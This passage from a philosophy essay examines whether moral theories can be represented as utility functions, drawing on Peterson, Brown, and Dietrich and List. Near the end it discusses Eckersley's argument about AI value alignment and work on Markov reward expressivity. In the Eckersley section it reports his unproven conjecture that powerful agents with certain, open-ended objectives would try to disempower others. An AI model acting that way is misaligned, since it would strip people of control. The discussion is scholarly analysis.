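Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict these failures. As Hedden explains it, the theorem covers any moral theory that sorts acts into finitely many categories, such as obligatory, permissible and wicked, and ranks those categories at least partially. For every such theory, there is a value function, the same for all agents, that gives each act at least as high an expected value as any act in an equally ranked or lower category.

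Even a ban on risk could fit expected utility theory. Suppose a theory only distinguishes between permissible and forbidden acts, and we include in each outcome the act that led to it. We can then assign an outcome 1 if the act was permissible and 0 if it was forbidden. If the theory forbids an act because of a small risk of murder, every possible outcome of that act gets 0, including those in which nobody dies, so the act's expected value is 0. This resembles Broome's treatment of unfairness and is open to the same objection, that the values merely restate the theory's verdicts.

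The restriction to finitely many categories matters because the stricter moralist's ranking has a separate level for every probability of a lie, and no redescription of outcomes can turn it into a ranking by expected value. If one could, the expected values would be a utility function for her acts, but no utility function represents her ranking.

Hedden also reports Erik Carlson's objection that the value function may not preserve the theory's categories, such as permissible and supererogatory. Many people think that giving a large sum to charity is supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires) and that keeping the money is permissible. Oddie and Milne can assign a higher value to donating the money than to keeping it. But expected value theory, as usually understood, permits only the acts with the highest expected value, so it makes donating obligatory and keeping the money wrong.

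Giving both acts the same value doesn't solve this, for the same reason that no single numbering fits the choices of Sartre's student. Hedden compares donating $1,000 online, donating it by post, and saving it. Neither donation is morally required over saving, but donating online is better than donating by post because the money arrives sooner at no extra cost. Saving therefore can't have the same value as both donations.

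## Which arguments that ethics cannot be a utility function succeed?

We can number these acts by moral merit, with 3 for donating online, 2 for donating by post and 1 for saving the money. We reach a wrong verdict only if we add the rule that we must always choose the act with the highest number. Much of the published debate about whether ethics can be a utility function is about that rule.

The rule that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a better outcome gives a version of consequentialism when combined with a ranking of outcomes. Consequentializing a moral theory means finding a ranking that makes this rule agree with the theory's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general recipe, which is to rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives. If a theory forbids breaking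 promises, for instance, we count a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome.

James Dreier and Douglas Portmore both defend this project, but for different reasons. Dreier argues that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are two notations for one view, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Portmore thinks they are different theories and that the counterpart can be the better one. The counterpart keeps what people find attractive in utilitarianism, but it doesn't permit killing an innocent person for a slight gain in total happiness.

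In *The Asymmetry Argument*, Peterson (2008) claims that every moral theory can be represented by a utility function. His example is Brutus deciding what to do about Caesar. Murdering Caesar and doing nothing are forbidden and get 0. Imprisoning him and forcing him to resign are permissible and get 1. Kindly asking him to resign is supererogatory and gets 2. As with the donations, the numbers rank the options correctly, but a rule of choosing the highest number would oblige Brutus to ask kindly. Peterson suggests that supererogation fits a form of consequentialism that requires only good enough outcomes.

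Here "some utility function" covers more than an assignment of real numbers. Peterson argues that real numbers don't suit every theory, because some theories include incomparable outcomes and others treat a violated right as infinitely worse than any ordinary loss. He allows ordered lists of numbers instead. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* reports that the 2010 version of the argument needs hyperreal numbers. With these extensions, the claim is compatible with the proof that some lexical rankings have no real-valued utility function. Peterson later gave up completeness too. His book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* denies that "at least as good consequences as" is a complete ordering, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

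### Brown's three conditions

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves exactly which theories the maximizing rule can accommodate. He models a theory as a function that takes an agent and a finite set of possible worlds she could bring about, and returns the worlds she may choose. The theory is consequentialist if a single complete and transitive ranking always puts exactly the permissible worlds at the top. This holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions.

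| Condition | What it requires | A view that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Any two people choosing among the same worlds may choose the same ones | You may not violate a right even to prevent others from violating more |
| No moral dilemmas | At least one available world is always permissible | Violating a right is always wrong, even when every option violates one |
| Dominance | If x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x | Any world with at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative is permissible |

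It is easy to see that consequentialism implies the conditions. To prove the reverse, Brown counts x as at least as good as y if x is permissible when x and y are the only options. This ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas. Agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone. The main task is to show that it is transitive:

1. Suppose that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. In a choice between x and z, only z is then permissible.
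2. Now make all three available. By dominance, x is wrong, because z is also there.
3. If y were permissible in this choice, x would be wrong in every choice that includes y. But x is permissible when y is the only alternative, so y must be wrong here.
4. If z were permissible, y would be wrong in every choice that includes z. But y is permissible when z is the only alternative, so z must be wrong too.
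5. All three options are wrong, which is a moral dilemma, and the conditions rule that out.

The conditions don't involve the parts of a world, and Brown explicitly declines to build additivity into consequentialism. He requires only a ranking, not real numbers. A theory on which we should first minimise suffering and then maximise pleasure meets all three conditions, but no utility function can represent it if both quantities are continuous.

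A theory can also violate the conditions even if a utility function represents its ranking of worlds. One form of satisficing utilitarianism, the 80% rule, permits any world with at least 80% of the highest total welfare available. If the available worlds have a total welfare of 100, 80 and 120, the rule permits 100 and 120 but not 80. If we replace 120 with 60, it permits both 100 and 80. No function can give its highest number to exactly the permissible worlds in both choices, because 100 and 80 would need equal numbers in the second choice and different numbers in the first. Total welfare still ranks all these worlds, and the satisficer rejects only the demand to maximise it. Dilemmas, supererogation and dependence on the available options concern which acts are permissible, which is a separate question from whether value is additive.

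Some consequentializers try to accommodate dilemmas anyway. Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, on which every option is worse than some alternative and therefore wrong. This may save consequentialism in a loose sense, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. He also suggests leaving the options incomparable, so that none is at least as good as all the others.

Brown replies that incomparability doesn't produce dilemmas. Suppose a guide promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If nothing is more impressive than the cathedral, he has kept his promise, even if Stonehenge is incomparable with it. Likewise, an option that no other option surpasses is one of the best, so a consequentialist must permit it. Any finite set of options includes at least one such option. Brown seems right to me about what "best" means. Dreier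 replies more simply that theories with dilemmas are implausible to begin with.

### One function for each person or moment

Many ordinary moral views are not agent-neutral. Suppose Abe breaks a promise in one world, while in another he keeps it but Bert and Carl break theirs. According to common sense, Abe should keep his promise, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Consequentializers such as Portmore therefore give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Abe's ranking puts the world where he breaks his promise below the other, because he has a special responsibility for what he does.

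Brown objects that people who follow different rankings aren't all maximizing one thing, the good. He considers a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But nobody chooses between one world as Abe and another as Bert, so many rankings of these pairs would give the same verdicts, and none of them would be *the* good. This is a strong objection to one utility function for everyone, but it doesn't count against a separate utility function for each person.

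The same difficulty can arise for a single person at different times. In *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a discussion of Peterson's claim on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considers an absolute ban on lying. At each moment, the ban gives infinite weight to not lying now. The commenter concludes that the agent needs a new utility function for almost every moment, because a single function that also gave infinite weight to later lies could permit a lie now to prevent them. Another commenter proposes a function over whole histories that assigns negative infinity to any history in which the agent lies. This works if she can avoid ever lying. But if she will lie tomorrow whatever she does today, every history gets negative infinity, and the function gives her no reason not to lie today.

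A different function over histories avoids both problems. It subtracts 1 for a lie at the first moment when the agent could lie, 1/3 for a lie at the second, 1/9 for a lie at the third, and so on. All the lies after the first moment together subtract at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, which is less than the 1 subtracted for lying at the first moment. The same is true at every later moment, so she never lies now to prevent later lies, however many there would be. Her past lies are the same in every history still open to her, so they don't affect her choice.

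One fixed function can therefore give the verdicts that seemed to need a new function at every moment. It is an odd account of value, since it ranks a life with a single early lie below a life with a thousand later ones. If the moments never end, there are uncountably many possible patterns of lying, so no utility function could represent a ranking that also used welfare to break ties between lives with the same pattern.

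### The biggest piece of cake

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss an example from Amartya Sen that violates dominance. At a dinner party it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is now the biggest, and you may take only the small one. No ranking of the three pieces gives both verdicts, because the medium and small pieces would have to be equally good in the first choice but not in the second.

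We could redescribe the options again to include everything else on the plate. But each option could then occur in only one choice, so some ranking would fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking merely restates the verdicts.

They propose to represent a theory by which properties of the options matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. In the cake example, the only property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, and having no relevant property outweighs having that one. With three pieces, the medium and small ones both lack the property, so both are permissible. With two, only the small one lacks it, so only the small one is permissible.

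This representation gives both each verdict and the reason for it. It also covers the 80% rule, if the property that matters is having at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. It can accommodate Larry Temkin's view that different factors matter in different comparisons, since the relevant properties may depend on the alternatives.

We can represent this rule numerically by giving 0 to taking a piece that isn't the biggest and −1 to taking one that is, then permitting whatever gets the highest number. So there is a utility function over pieces described by whether they are the biggest, but none over the pieces themselves. This redescription is much better than one that includes the whole plate, because it adds only one fact and greed explains why that fact matters. Dietrich and List's method faces a similar danger, because it can represent every set of verdicts, however absurd, if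 any property can count as relevant, including "being this option in this context". They therefore suggest restricting the properties that a theory may use.

For supererogation, they add a second function that selects, from the permissible options, those that a saint or hero would choose. In the donation example, saving the money is permissible but only donating online is saintly. A doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, *An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories* (2026), develops this kind of approach. It finds that one relation over the options can represent permissibility, and another over the permissible options can represent supererogation, as long as the verdicts are "binary and coherent". Roughly, verdicts are binary if comparisons between pairs settle every larger choice. The rule about cake fails this condition, and the thesis leaves such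 rules to future research. It also finds the general representation too coarse to capture how some theories treat uncertainty, and uses results from rational choice theory to give finer ones for classical utilitarianism and deontology.

### Is the representation trivial?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that a utility function can represent any agent by assigning 1 to whatever she wants to do and 0 to whatever she doesn't. This is true but uninformative, and the recipe for consequentializing can look similarly uninformative.

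Peterson considers concluding from his result that it is virtually impossible not to be a consequentialist. The argument is that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, but theories of rights and duties can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences. This asymmetry disappears if both sides may redescribe what matters, which is a serious problem for the argument. Other participants in the debate answer that "always maximise utility" is itself a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Kant. If we say that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, we have turned utilitarianism into a Kantian theory.

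Consequentializers have two good replies to the charge of triviality. Brown's theorem shows that the maximizing rule excludes some views if we hold the descriptions of the options fixed. And we can test a ranking against judgements about what people should prefer, which don't always match judgements about what they should do. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller one. I should arguably hope that he rescues my child's group, even if he ought to rescue the other. If a ranking fits many independent judgements of this kind, it isn't just a restatement of the theory's verdicts.

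The charge of triviality can't show that ethics has no utility function, because a trivial utility function is still a utility function. It does defeat arguments that infer the truth of consequentialism from the existence of such a function.

### What the numbers leave unexplained

Even a ranking that gives all the right verdicts may give the wrong reasons for them. W. D. Ross thought that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, while a consequentialist has to say that it is wrong because it is bad. Christopher Howard raises a related objection using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A Kantian forbids the killing because of the sixth person's value. Howard argues that a consequentialist who reaches the same verdict must appeal to a self-indulgent preference for not killing anyone yourself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia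 of Philosophy, consequentializers can reply that respect for the sixth person justifies this preference. That answers the charge of self-indulgence, but the preference then seems like an unnecessary step between respect and the duty not to kill.

Hurley presents consequentializers with a dilemma in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*. His example, from Derek Parfit, is a gangster who pays for his coffee, but not for the reasons that would move a just person. On Aristotle's view, the gangster does the just thing but doesn't act justly. If outcomes leave out people's reasons for acting, the ranking can't capture the verdict that he doesn't act justly. If outcomes include those reasons, the best outcome is that someone does the right thing for the right reasons, and Hurley argues that the ranking just restates Aristotle's theory. In this second case, Hurley concedes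 that a ranking with the right verdicts exists. His argument is therefore about whether Aristotle's theory becomes consequentialist, and someone who only wants a utility function can accept it.

Schroeder shows how a single ranking can also hide moral distinctions. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would call this wrong but think it has a better outcome than respecting the parents' decision. A ranking that has to match permissibility puts the vaccination below every permissible alternative, and it does the same with giving slightly too little to charity. We would need separate rankings for the goodness of outcomes and for violated constraints to see how the two acts differ. Dreier would answer that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from what we should choose. Schroeder replies that many deontologists do have one, since they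 think the goodness of an outcome is one of several things that make an act worth choosing.

He also argues that the choice of format can have practical effects. Health economists often compare policies by disability-adjusted life years, a summary measure of a population's health. In 1996, Christopher Murray cited a lot of evidence that people care about how health is distributed, but he left distribution out of the measure because the evidence conflicted. The plain sum became the default, and policymakers don't always realise what it omits. A utility function doesn't have to be a plain sum, as the square-root and rank-weighted views show, so the mistake here is treating the simplest function as neutral.

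Seth Lazar's practical reason for consequentializing is that it lets him extend a theory of duties to choices under uncertainty. This requires more than an ordering of outcomes, as the moralist's two numberings of apology and forgiveness showed. Schroeder adds that a Kantian who judges acts by the principles behind them may not even face the question of how to rank an act that might or might not fulfil a duty.

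### Eckersley's argument about AI

Peter Eckersley (2019) applied impossibility theorems from ethics to artificial intelligence in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time, should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

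The simplest theorem he uses is by Gustaf Arrhenius and concerns populations of different sizes. It shows that four attractive conditions lead to a contradiction. We can see this by starting with a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100:

1. Raise everyone to 101 and add a huge crowd of people with a welfare of 1. By the dominance addition condition, improving existing lives and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
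2. Give everyone in the enlarged population a welfare of 2 instead. By the inequality aversion condition, this is at least as good if the crowd is large enough.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By the egalitarian dominance condition, this is better.
4. Compare the result with the original population. By the quality condition, some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Suppose that the original population is one of these.

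The first three steps imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original, and the fourth implies that it isn't. No transitive ranking meets all four conditions, whether or not a utility function can represent it. This doesn't show that any particular ranking lacks a utility function. Total welfare is a utility function that violates the quality condition, and average welfare is one that violates the dominance addition condition, because adding the crowd lowers the average.

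Eckersley recognises that we could reject one of the conditions, but he argues that building such a choice into an AI system would be irresponsible while people are so uncertain and divided about which condition to reject. He also argues that learning the objective from human feedback wouldn't help if the system still learns a complete ranking. The argument now depends on moral uncertainty and politics, and it would apply even if the correct moral ranking had a utility function.

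Eckersley considers two alternatives. One is an incomplete ranking that leaves some of the steps undecided. He proves that at least two steps must be undecided, because if only one were, transitivity and the other steps would settle it. An incomplete ranking still doesn't meet the conditions, since they require one population to be at least as good as another and it leaves the two incomparable, though it doesn't reverse their order.

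The other alternative assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one condition, so in a cycle of n steps some condition has at least a 1/n chance of being violated. With four steps, the best we can do is four equally likely rankings that each violate a different condition, so that every condition has a 25% chance of being violated. If each ranking has a utility function on a common scale, averaging the four functions would give another utility function, which would also violate some condition.

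Eckersley suggests instead that the system act only if one option is sufficiently more likely to be best than the next, and otherwise ask for supervision. That is a sensible precaution for designers who don't know which moral theory is true. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives generally won't.

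### Rewards that add up over time

Another argument from AI research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. The reward hypothesis says that every goal can be expressed as maximizing such a total. A reward function is Markov if each reward depends only on the program's current situation and action, not on earlier events.

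*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of specifying a task and proves that each allows some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists and detect when none does.

For example, suppose a program decides on two equally deserving applications, one after the other, and must treat them alike. Approving both and rejecting both are equally acceptable, but approving only one is unacceptable. The second decision must therefore earn a higher reward if it matches the first than if it doesn't. A Markov reward can't meet this requirement unless the program's current situation includes a record of the first decision. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it multiplies the rewards for approving and rejecting by the same positive number.

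A utility function over whole histories can do this by assigning 1 to the two histories in which the applicants receive the same treatment and 0 to the other two. The example has the same structure as the ranking of apology and forgiveness. We can also restore the sum by changing the parts. If the program's situation at the second step includes its first decision, we can reward it for repeating that decision.

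*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* sets aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because Markov rewards are standard in the field. Its result is therefore about a particular kind of additivity. If a program runs for a fixed number of steps with finitely many possibilities at each, it has finitely many histories, and every complete and transitive ranking of them has a utility function. If it runs forever, there can be uncountably many histories, and such a ranking has a utility function only if it also has a countable order-dense subset.

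*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for Markov rewards to express multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what a program could do as well as what it does.

Functions over whole histories can express some of the risk-sensitive tasks that Markov rewards can't. Suppose a program can gain 0 or 4 points at each of two steps, and the value of a history is the square root of its total points. An even chance of gaining 4 points at both steps or at neither is worth (2.83 + 0)/2 = 1.41. An even chance of gaining them at only the first step or only the second is worth 2. Any sum of separate rewards for the two steps would make these prospects equally good, for the same reason that Harsanyi's conditions make shared and opposite fates equally good. But the square root of the total is still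 an ordinary utility function over histories, and the program can maximise its expected value.

Even a function over whole histories cannot represent some modal tasks. Suppose a program must always leave itself a way back to where it started. Two programs might go through the same events, although only one could have turned back. A function of what actually happened gives both the same number. We can distinguish them only if the history includes what each program could have done, much as Broome includes the fairness of the toss in the outcome when Ann gets the kidney.
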